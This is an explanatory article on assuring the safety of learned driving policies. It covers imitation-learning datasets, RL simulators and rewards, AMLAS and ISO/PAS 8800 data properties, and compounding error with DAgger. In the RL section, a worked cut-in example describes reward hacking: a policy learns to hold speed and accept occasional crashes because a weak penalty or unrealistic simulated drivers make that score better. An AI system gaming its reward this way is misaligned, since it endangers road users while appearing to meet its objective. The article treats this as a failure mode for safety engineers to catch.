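# Safety analysis of learned driving policies: checking the dataset for supervised learning and the simulator for reinforcement learning

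## What is a learned driving policy, and why does its safety depend on what it learned from?

A driving policy is the part of an automated car that decides how to drive. Mathematically, it is a function that takes in what the car senses and outputs a planned path or commands for steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can write this function by hand as rules, or they can have a computer adjust the parameters of a neural network, often millions of them, until it drives acceptably. The trained network is called a learned policy. The idea goes back to the late 1980s and Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small network that computed a steering angle from camera and range-finder images. ALVINN steered a car along lanes on public roads, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

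In the usual notation, the situation is a state $s$, the response is an action $a$ and the policy is $\pi$, so $a = \pi(s)$. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, a vehicle's state holds its position, velocity and heading, and an action is an acceleration and a steering angle. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) distinguish the state, which describes the surroundings completely, from the observation the policy receives, such as one frame from a front-facing camera. This distinction matters for safety because a motorcycle hidden behind a lorry, for instance, is part of the state but missing from the observation.

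On a busy motorway, a car with a learned policy is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 42 km/h moves into its lane 15 metres ahead. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision (the time left before impact if neither car changes speed) is three seconds. If the policy brakes at once, a deceleration of about 0.8 m/s² is just enough to match speeds before the cars touch, and passengers would barely notice it. If it brakes after two seconds, the car needs 2.5 m/s², and after two and a half seconds it needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking.

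UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems, covers this situation in a paragraph on cutting-in vehicles. According to the text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the system must avoid a collision if the other car keeps to its lower speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the distance meets a time-to-collision formula. In conditions that the text does not specify, the system must do what a "competent and careful human driver" could do. The regulation sets the required result, but how a policy comes to brake in time depends on how it learned.

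### Learning from recorded driving

In imitation learning the policy copies people. A human drives a car full of sensors, and a computer stores each situation together with what the driver did in it; such a recorded stretch of driving is a demonstration. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats the driver's action as the correct answer and trains the network to predict it. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, define the quantity that training minimises as an average over all the recorded situations:

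$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{\ell(\pi_\theta(s_1), a_1) + \ell(\pi_\theta(s_2), a_2) + \dots + \ell(\pi_\theta(s_N), a_N)}{N}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $N$ for the number of recorded situations, $s_1$ for the first situation and $a_1$ for the driver's action in it, and so on up to the last. The function $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the driver's. For continuous quantities such as acceleration, it is typically the squared difference.

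Suppose the recordings include the motorway cut-in, in which the driver braked at 1.2 m/s². An untrained network might output no braking, which gives a squared error of 1.44. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the output for similar situations is close to 1.2. The trained policy brakes when a car cuts in because the recorded drivers did.

The formula has no term for collisions. Braking at 0.7 m/s² and braking at 1.7 m/s² both differ from the driver's action by 0.5 m/s², so they have the same error, even though the weaker braking leaves less room. If the recorded drivers habitually braked late, a policy that brakes late will score very well.

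A shortage of examples is harder to notice because rare situations barely affect the average loss. In an invented example, only 200 of a million recorded situations are cut-ins, and the policy ignores all of them, with a squared error of 1.44 each. This adds 0.000288 to the average loss. An error of 0.017 m/s² in every situation, too small for anyone to feel, would add about as much. Engineers who looked only at the average could not tell the two problems apart. Tampuu and colleagues point out that driving straight at a steady speed dominates driving datasets, and that optimising a model for average accuracy may make it worse at rare, difficult cases in exchange for imitating the common ones more precisely.

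### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy using numerical rewards for the results of its actions, so it doesn't need recorded driving. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) describes this loop using the standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process. An episode begins in a state drawn from a range of starting situations. At each time step, the policy observes the state and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the policy receives a reward for that transition.

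"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant. Positions alone cannot distinguish a neighbouring car that is keeping its lane from one that has begun to cross the line, so the state needs velocities too. The present state and action may determine the next state exactly, or only the probability of each possible next state. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) uses probabilities, which suits traffic because another driver can respond to the same manoeuvre in different ways.

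Training looks for the parameters that make the expected total reward as large as possible. Written out term by term, the total that Rahmani and colleagues define is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \right]$$

The first reward is $r_0$, the last is $r_T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything that might happen when the policy drives. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its value affects safety. At ten steps per second, a crash three seconds away lies 30 steps ahead. Its penalty counts at 74% of full size with $\gamma = 0.99$, but at only 4% with $\gamma = 0.9$, where braking early adds little to the discounted total.

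Because learning by trial and error involves making mistakes, the training usually takes place in a simulator. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) analysed around 100 peer-reviewed papers that all used the same open-source simulator, CARLA. A simulator determines the result of each action. Engineers write the reward, which for driving typically combines progress towards the destination, lane keeping, collision avoidance and comfort.

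In the simulated version of the cut-in, the policy at first does more or less random things, and some of them end in a crash. Suppose the reward is one point per metre of progress, and that braking for the slower car costs 20 metres over the next few seconds. Holding speed costs nothing if the other driver accelerates out of the way, but in one simulated cut-in out of ten the other driver does not, and the cars collide. (The sums below leave out discounting and the progress lost after a crash.)

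With a penalty of 100 points per crash, a policy that holds its speed loses 10 points on average, and one that brakes loses 20. Holding speed therefore scores better, even though it leads to a crash in a tenth of all cut-ins. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term reward hacking for cases like this, where the policy that optimises the reward behaves in an undesirable way. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points fixes the problem here, because holding speed then loses 100 points on average, more than braking does.

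If that penalty stays the same but the simulated drivers now accelerate out of the way in 99 cut-ins out of 100, holding speed again loses an average of 10 points, and the policy again learns not to brake. On a real road where one driver in ten fails to make room, it would crash as often as the policy with the badly chosen penalty. An engineer who checked only the reward would miss the problem.

The choice of situations also matters, because a policy that never encounters a cut-in during training has no chance to learn how to handle one. Abdelhamid (2025), in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, therefore builds training around chosen scenarios, including rare and difficult ones. Removing parts of the system one at a time confirmed that the variety of scenarios was essential to its results. The learning environment consists of the simulated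 vehicle, sensors, road users, scenarios and reward.

A policy can learn sensible-looking behaviour around other cars without expert demonstrations, as the one in *TerraTransfer* (2026) did. In a simulated test, it travels slowly beside a vehicle that might cut in, then accelerates and overtakes once that vehicle stays where it is. The paper attributes this to the policy waiting until the other driver's intention is clear. That may be right, but the evidence shown for this scene is three camera frames and a speed curve, and a policy that responds only to the width of the gap could produce the same curve.

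### Why reading the code settles so little

When a car follows hand-written rules, an engineer can look up the reason for its behavior. A rule might make the car brake whenever a vehicle enters the lane with a time to collision below four seconds. A reviewer can read that rule, argue that the threshold should be five seconds, and ask what happens if the radar misses the vehicle. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars, ran on about thirty software modules in six layers. Tampuu and colleagues note that when a modular system like this misbehaves, engineers can trace the error to the module at fault.

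Reading hand-written driving code shows what the car will do in the situations its programmers thought of, but not whether they thought of enough situations. The paper gives the example of a ball that rolls onto the road. In a residential street the car should slow down, because a child may follow. On a motorway, sharp braking may cause a rear-end collision that is worse than hitting the ball. The programmers have to think of balls in advance, make the car detect them, and set a different penalty for hitting them in each setting.

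The code of a learned policy defines a network and a procedure for training it, and need not mention cut-ins. The policy's behaviour is encoded in the network's parameters, which nobody can read as rules. Because training sets those parameters, the same code can produce a cautious policy from one dataset and a reckless one from another. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude that engineers cannot directly apply the analytical methods they use on explicit models. The assumptions that a designer once wrote down are now implicit in the network's architecture and training data, so analysts have to check them there. Further training also changes the parameters, so a proof or validation of the earlier version no longer applies.

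The training data only partly determine how a policy behaves. According to Tampuu and colleagues, the same network can develop qualitatively different driving behaviour if only its random starting values or the order of its training examples change. A bad policy can therefore result from a bad dataset, but it can also result from a good one.

### Operational design domain, safety case and AMLAS

The claim "the policy brakes safely for cut-ins" can be checked only if it also states where and when it applies. The operational design domain (ODD) specifies this. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026) defines the ODD as the external conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to operate, typically road, traffic, weather and lighting. For example, according to the text on MarkLines, Regulation 157 allows the system to operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians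 and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions, and its original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. A dataset or simulator can be checked against the ODD, which lists the conditions it ought to contain.

The claim then needs an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a way to build one for a machine-learned component. Their method, from the University of York, has six stages. Applied to the cut-in, they would run roughly like this:

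1. Safety assurance scoping: the team takes the safety requirements for the whole car and decides which of them fall to the learned component. Not hitting a vehicle that cuts in is one.
2. Safety requirements: engineers translate this into something they can measure on the model, such as a minimum deceleration for given gaps and closing speeds, in rain as well as in the dry.
3. Data management: they specify what the data must be like (relevant, complete, accurate and balanced) and assemble separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
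4. Model learning: developers train candidate models and compare them on the internal test data.
5. Model verification: the chosen model faces the requirements again, on data that played no part in its development.
6. Model deployment: engineers install the model in the car and test the two together.

Each stage produces a written part of the argument, and a failure at any stage can mean returning to an earlier one. If a policy misses cut-ins during verification, the team may need new recordings, or the requirement may have been wrong.

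AMLAS emphasises data because it treats data as "encoding the requirements which will be embodied in the resulting ML model". It was written mainly for supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning. An RL policy generates its experience as it acts, so there is no finished dataset to inspect beforehand. Imrie and colleagues therefore adapted AMLAS into AMLAS-RL, which examines the simulator that produces this experience.

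The thesis to test is therefore that safety analysis should focus mainly on the dataset for a policy that imitates, and on the simulator and reward for a policy that learns by trial and error. Some policies learn in both ways, which complicates the division. Either kind of policy still needs tests of the finished system, because the thesis concerns only the source of the behaviour. A policy that learned from flawless recordings may still depend on a camera that loses the other car in low sun. Ullrich and colleagues consider real-world validation indispensable. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the global rules for automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, rest on a safety case for the system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists virtual,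 track and real-world testing among the manufacturer's duties.

Checking what a policy learned from is useful even though the finished car must also pass tests. Tests only sample the situations a car will meet, and testers who know that a dataset has almost no cut-ins in the rain can test for them. Knowing the source also helps engineers fix failures. Two cars may fail the same cut-in test by braking too late. If the first car's policy learned from recordings, it may need more demonstrations of cut-ins, or demonstrations by better drivers. If the second car's policy learned in a simulator, more recordings of good driving would help only if someone used them to correct the simulated traffic or the reward.

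## What must be shown about a dataset of human driving?

A dataset safety analysis starts with an accident and works back to the recordings. For each hazard, the analysts write a safety requirement on the policy, derive a requirement on the data, choose a measurable indicator, collect evidence and state what risk remains. In the example used here, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked on a city street at night, and the car does not stop in time to avoid a collision.

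### From the street to the dataset

Engineers identify hazards by analysing the whole car, a step that ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) leaves to other standards. For example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for an emergency brake that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians, and which its developers built and tested only in simulation. In a workshop, the developers identified two hazards: the car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for something else, which they called ghost braking. Both hazards matter for a learned driving policy, because if it brakes hard beside every parked van, the car will avoid hitting pedestrians but another car will eventually hit it from behind.

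The requirement on the policy follows from the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, stops after

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the pedestrian comes into view 12 metres ahead, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car needs 23 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. Even if it reacted instantly, it would need 16 metres. From 30 km/h, it needs 10 metres, including the half-second reaction. The policy therefore has to slow the car before anyone is visible. The requirement might be that, at night, the car passes a parked vehicle at no more than 30 km/h if the vehicle hides the pavement and a pedestrian could appear 12 metres ahead.

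*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sets a different kind of requirement. When the time to collision is under four seconds, the network must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. These requirements suit an emergency brake, but a car could meet both and still hit the pedestrian behind the van, who is hidden until the car is 12 metres away.

An imitation-learned policy gets its speed from the recorded drivers. The recordings must therefore include drivers passing parked vans and lorries at night, in wet and dry weather, on streets like those in the ODD, at a speed the safety requirement allows. Some of the recordings should include a pedestrian stepping out into the road.

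For the indicator, the analysts should count passes, not frames. At ten images per second, a six-second pass yields 60 frames, so 12,000 frames may come from only 200 passes, and those may involve the same few vans on one street. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit finds 200 passes on 40 streets. In 31 passes the driver was travelling at 30 km/h or less, and in two a pedestrian stepped out. These figures would already show that most of the drivers are setting the wrong example.

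The evidence consists of the queries behind such counts, a log of how the team collected and processed the data, and reviews by people who did not collect it. The SMIRK team had its data specification formally inspected. Reviewers from several organisations read it separately, each from an assigned perspective, then met to combine their findings and later checked the corrections. An inspection like this can catch a missing requirement, but the counts are needed to check whether the recordings meet the requirements.

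*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test a module that checks whether the car is on a permitted road. Testers measure how often the module fails, convert this rate into a risk and compare it with a target, such as at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the engineers tighten the requirements and test again.

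That procedure measures the trained system. Nobody has a formula that turns "two pedestrians in 200 passes" into collisions per million kilometres, and Ullrich and colleagues consider it still unclear how biased, shifted or poor data affect safety. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues write that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements, and that it can only make it possible to develop one that does.

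### Relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness

AMLAS sorts data requirements under four properties. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies them to a network that recognises British road signs. A limit on the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles leads to a requirement to detect them in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The example is useful because its data fall short in several places.

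Relevance is the extent to which the data match the car and the roads it will use. The sign images came from Germany, so the team removed signs that do not exist in Britain. It also had to argue that the different camera was comparable. Recordings of German drivers would need more than that, because Germans drive on the right and pass a parked van on its left. A camera mounted high on a lorry would also be a problem, because it might show a pedestrian whom a parked van would hide from a car's camera.

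A dataset is accurate if its labels are right. Annotators had to draw each box around the whole sign, including any part behind a branch, and the team checked random samples.

Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. The requirement was an equal number for every sign, but the dataset had too few of the signs that warn of particular animals. The team merged these into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs, which made the counts equal but added no new pictures of the rare signs. In the van example, exact equality could do harm. If a pedestrian emerged in half of all recorded passes, the policy might learn to expect one behind every second van.

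Recorded driving is badly unbalanced, with few examples of events such as braking and pulling away from rest. *RedLight-VLA* (Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) finds these events automatically from the car's recorded motion. It marks an example if the car slows at more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second, or at more than 3 m/s² at any instant, and it uses similar rules for pulling away from rest. Marked examples then count for up to 15 times as much in training. An auditor could use the same rules to count the braking events in a dataset.

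The method's benefits were modest. Combined with a second change, which trained the network to identify traffic lights and stop lines, it reduced the share of cases in which the policy overshot the line at a red light from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Weighting also cannot help with a situation that nobody recorded, because the dataset has no examples of it to weight.

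Completeness is how well the data cover the variation in conditions. The sign example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes of sign, which is more than the roughly 52,000 original images. Some combinations are impossible, and the requirement covers only viable ones, but even a sensible list of conditions can quickly produce more combinations than a dataset has images. The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

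### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The specification divides this work into phases over a dataset's lifetime. According to its contents list, the phases after the safety analysis are requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks whether the dataset meets its written requirements, such as containing 500 night-time passes. Validation checks whether the dataset is fit for its purpose, which it may not be if all 500 passes took place under bright street lamps. Maintenance keeps the dataset up to date.

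*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) expands these phases into a framework, with safety analysis repeated during requirements, design and implementation. One method of analysis is to apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset. For the van, "no" might suggest that no pedestrian in the data steps out at night, and "wrong" that the drivers braked too late.

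They also list nine safety properties from the specification. Two of these, accuracy and completeness, are familiar from AMLAS. The table gives the other seven, with invented examples.

| Property | Meaning | How a dataset could fail in the case of the van |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The data correspond to what really happened | The brake sensor's clock runs 0.3 seconds late, so the driver seems to react late |
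| Independence | No information leaks between training and test data | The same van, on the same night, appears in both |
| Integrity | Storage and processing have not damaged the data | Image compression has erased a dark coat against a dark wall |
| Representativeness | The mix of data fits the intended ODD | The car will drive until 2 a.m., but the recordings stop at 10 p.m. |
| Temporality | The data are not out of date | The city has since lowered the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h |
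| Traceability | Engineers can reconstruct which data they used, and how | After a collision, nobody can tell which passes trained that version |
| Verifiability | An objective procedure can check the data | The requirement says "enough vans" and gives no number |

Representativeness and balance conflict because representative data contain few examples of rare events. Using separate datasets for development and verification eases this conflict. Hawkins wants balanced data for development but advises against balancing the verification data in the same way, and adds difficult combinations to the verification data, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

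Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if a team splits frames at random between the training and test data, the two sets will not be independent. Keeping each recording within one set is not enough if the cars keep returning to the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, that found the same places in the training and test data. When its researchers separated the data by location, the measured performance of systems that draw road maps dropped significantly. For demonstrations, it would also make sense to separate the data by driver, because otherwise a policy can score well by reproducing the habits of drivers in its training data.

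Published datasets document this property poorly. In their review, Abbaspour and colleagues found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability for nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness, and none of independence.

Their own case study is about perception, so the labels identify what each part of an image shows, such as road or pedestrian, rather than what a driver did. One requirement asks for at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 fails if annotators have finished only 9,500 of them. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 is enough for the ODD, but the study gives no calculation for this, and 10,000 images all taken at noon would meet the requirement. The requirement would show even less about a dataset of demonstrations, because the car labels every frame automatically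 by recording the driver's action.

Another requirement allows at most 70% of an annotated pedestrian to be hidden. This limit may make sense for drawing outlines, because annotators can only guess at what they cannot see. But in the van example, it excludes frames that the dataset should keep. Someone who leans out to check for traffic may stay more than 70% hidden for several seconds, and a good driver slows down during those seconds.

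### When the label is a driver's action

The sign team could keep its labels when it added synthetic rain to its images, because a stop sign is still a stop sign in the rain. In a recording of human driving, the label is the driver's action, and adding rain makes it wrong. Someone who braked 20 metres before the van on a dry road would probably have braked earlier on a wet one.

An accurate label can also record bad driving, such as "58" for a driver who passes the van at 58 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Software can find such cases by comparing the recorded speed with a map of speed limits, and similar checks work for red lights and following distances. Carelessness is harder to find, because a driver looking at a phone and a driver who has checked that the street is empty may produce identical recordings unless a camera also filmed the driver.

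Some illegal actions should stay in the dataset. If a van blocks the lane, drivers may cross a solid line to get past, and a policy trained without such examples might wait behind the van indefinitely. Legal driving is also not always good enough, since 50 km/h may be within the limit but far too fast for a 12-metre gap. The team needs its own written standard for a good demonstration and has to defend it in the safety case.

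Sometimes a driver acts well for a reason that the model's input doesn't show. The model that Sai Sudhakar and colleagues trained receives five front-camera images covering about half a second. A driver who saw a child walk behind a van three seconds earlier will slow down, but the images show only the van. With enough such examples, the policy may learn to brake a little for all vans, or for some irrelevant detail that the examples share.

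*LEAD* (2025) examines the same mismatch in simulation, where the demonstrator is a program with access to the simulator's internal data. It can react to road users outside the learner's sensor coverage, and it follows a detailed route while the learner gets only a few target points. *LEAD* restricts what the demonstrator can use. Nobody can restrict a human driver's memory this way, so a team that records people has to give the policy more sensors or a longer history, or find and discard the affected recordings.

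Good drivers also differ. Suppose a box is lying in the middle of the lane, and half of the drivers steer one metre to the left while the other half steer one metre to the right. If the policy outputs a single sideways position $x$, the average squared error is

$$\frac{(x-1)^2 + (x+1)^2}{2} = x^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. The policy learns to drive straight into the box, although every demonstration was good. A network that gives a probability for each of several manoeuvres can avoid this by making left and right likely and the middle unlikely. Whether the disagreement is a defect in the data thus depends on the type of model, and an auditor who has only the dataset cannot settle it.

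With ordinary labels, disagreement usually means somebody is wrong. Hawkins and colleagues mention a medical model that made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled its labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. A panel of driving instructors could review clips of the van the same way. They could agree that 50 km/h was too fast, but they would have no reason to pick one correct way round the box.

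The more carefully people drive, the fewer examples their recordings contain of recovering from danger, because they seldom come close to crashing. A policy needs these examples because its own small errors can carry it into positions that the drivers never reached. Careless drivers have more near-crashes, but their ordinary driving is a poor example for the policy to learn from. A team could keep the recovery and discard the seconds before it, provided that the recovery was skilful and not just lucky. The team cannot stage near-crashes on public roads. Hawkins and colleagues give a young child crossing in front of a fast car as an example of data that are not practicable to gather, and ask the team to justify the absence of such data.

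### How many kilometres does it take?

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at night, at dangerously short range, once in 10 million km of driving. The figure is invented, but it allows a calculation. If these events occur independently and at a constant average rate, the probability that $D$ kilometres of recordings contain none is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-D/10{,}000{,}000}$$

If an event occurs on average once every 10 million km, the probability that a dataset of 1 million km contains no example of it is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of at least one example, the team needs $10{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 20$, or about 30 million km.

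One example is very little to learn from, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 157 million km. The same event cannot be used in all three of the datasets that AMLAS requires, so giving each a 95% chance of at least one example takes about 90 million km in total. The formula also assumes that each kilometre is independent of the others, but cars that circle the same district each night meet few new situations for the distance they drive.

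Large fleets do drive such distances. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, which would include about 1,400 of these events at the assumed rate. But in supervised driving the software drives while a person watches, so most of the recorded actions are the software's, not human demonstrations. Finding the 1,400 events would also require a description of what to look for.

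The van is only one of very many dangerous situations, and this is the greater difficulty. If there were 1,000 such situations, each occurring once in 10 million km, a dataset of 1 million km would lack about 905 of them. A dataset of 30 million km would still lack about 50, and a car would meet one of those 50 every 200,000 km on average. Under a target of one undesired event per million km, the policy could fail in at most one in five of these encounters, even if it handled everything else perfectly.

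### Why nobody can write the full list

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the University of York, calls for sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined environment. An auditor could check this only against a complete list of scenarios, which is usually made by choosing the dimensions that vary and listing every combination of their values. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a sign detector. With 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, they get 16,856 combinations. They concede that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and ask developers to identify those with no data and explain why the gaps are acceptable.

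This works for gaps in the grid, but it can't reveal a dimension that nobody thought to include. A grid for the van might include darkness, rain, street width and the pedestrian's clothing. If it omits whether the van's hazard lights are flashing, the dataset can fill every cell and still contain no example of a pedestrian stepping out of their glare. Hand-written driving rules have the same weakness, because programmers have to foresee every situation. Learning from data spares them that task, but whoever checks the dataset still has to do it.

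Teams can add to the list during verification. Under AMLAS, a separate group builds the verification data, looks for realistic ways to make the model fail and keeps the details from the developers, who might otherwise fix only the individual examples. Cars in use provide more cases. In the cycle that Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel, engineers collect the system's mistakes, correct the labels and retrain it. This cycle would add a pedestrian in the glare of hazard lights to the grid only after a car had encountered one.

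## Why can a policy trained on good demonstrations still drive unsafely?

Even if a dataset has no gaps and every recorded driver drove well, a policy trained on it could still hit the parked van, because no policy copies its drivers perfectly. Good drivers pass the van about a metre away, heading straight down the lane. If the policy's heading is half a degree off at 50 km/h, the car drifts 12 cm sideways every second and after five seconds is 60 cm from where a recorded driver would have been. No demonstration shows how to steer back from there, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake, which may take the car further out.

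A driving policy's actions determine its next situation, so an error can lead it into situations unlike those in its training data, where it is more likely to make further errors. This self-caused distribution shift leads to what is called compounding error. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem. For example, a network that misreads one road sign has no effect on which sign it receives next.

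### How fast mistakes can add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on how much a policy's departures from the driver's actions can add to the expected cost of a drive. Suppose a drive has $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the total expected cost. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the probability that the policy departs from the driver's action at decision $i$ in the situations the driver visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_i$ over the drive.

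Until its first mistake, the policy is in situations that the driver would also have reached, so these probabilities apply. The chance that it has gone wrong by decision $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$. Now assume the worst, that after one mistake every decision costs 1. The extra cost at decision $t$ is then at most that same sum, which cannot exceed the full sum $T\epsilon$. Adding up all $T$ decisions gives

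$$J(\text{policy}) - J(\text{driver}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t) \le T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving has $T = 600$. Suppose the policy chooses differently from the driver once in 10,000 decisions. If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, it would make 0.06 of them per minute on average. The bound allows $360{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 36$ bad decisions in one minute and 144 in two.

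The figure of 36 applies only if all the mistakes come at the first decision. If they are spread evenly and the car never recovers, the average is about 18 bad decisions, because the policy goes wrong in about 6% of one-minute drives and then stays wrong for half a minute on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems errors do accumulate this fast. Driving is usually more forgiving because a car that is 60 cm off its line can steer back, but a policy may not do so if its demonstrations never showed such a recovery.

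### DAgger: asking the expert where the policy goes wrong

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of them, and add these examples to the dataset.
4. Retrain the policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

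After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\epsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy over all the situations collected in $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always repair a mistake, and each mistake adds at most five bad decisions, then $u = 5$. With the same error rate as before, the middle term is $5 \times 600 \times 0.0001 = 0.3$, compared with 36 for plain imitation. But the expert can't repair a mistake such as hitting the pedestrian. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

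Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering. With plain imitation, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off.

DAgger's second step lets a partly trained policy drive, which is harmless on a virtual track but dangerous on a street. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, acknowledge that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that such a policy would reach. A team can run DAgger in a simulator instead, but then the corrections are only as good as the simulated situations.

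### Do the mistakes have to compound?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which behaviour cloning avoids this growth without any extra corrections. In their version, the policy gives a probability to each possible action, and training minimises the sum of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the expert's action. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this "log loss" scores the policy on how likely it makes each recorded drive as a whole. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

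$$\text{expert's reward} - \text{policy's reward} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $R$ is the largest total reward that a drive can earn. The length of the drive does not appear. If each drive simply passes or fails, then $R = 1$, and learning ten-minute drives takes no more recordings than learning one-minute drives, though each recording is longer. If every decision can earn a point, $R$ grows with the length of the drive, and so does the bound, but only linearly. The analysis works because it limits the chance of going wrong anywhere in a drive (the 6% in the earlier example), so there is no error rate per decision to multiply. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall did not grow with length.

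The result requires that one of the available policies match the expert exactly. In driving, this condition fails whenever the driver acts on something the model does not receive, such as the memory of a child behind the van. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no available policy matches the expert, the error can again grow with the length of the decision sequence, even with log loss. It also proves that no training objective that adds up errors decision by decision can fully avoid this. Foster and colleagues expect that imitation from recordings is often unstable in practice, and that corrections from the expert help in ways their theory does not capture.

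A policy can reproduce a chess move exactly, but it can only approximate a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, even when disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably, there are systems in which every smooth, deterministic policy has an exponentially larger error in use than on the recordings. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. The right response in one makes the other unstable, so a policy that imitates well will fail in one of them. If each decision multiplied the error by 1.01, the error would grow about 390-fold in a minute at ten decisions a second. With a factor of 1.02, it would grow about 145,000-fold.

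They also found that action chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before observing again. Demonstrations that cover enough different states can also help prevent this growth. But if disturbances do not die out, in some systems no method that learns only from the expert's normal behaviour can avoid it. A car is closer to this harder case because a small steering error keeps moving it sideways, although a controller that holds the car to a planned path adds some stability.

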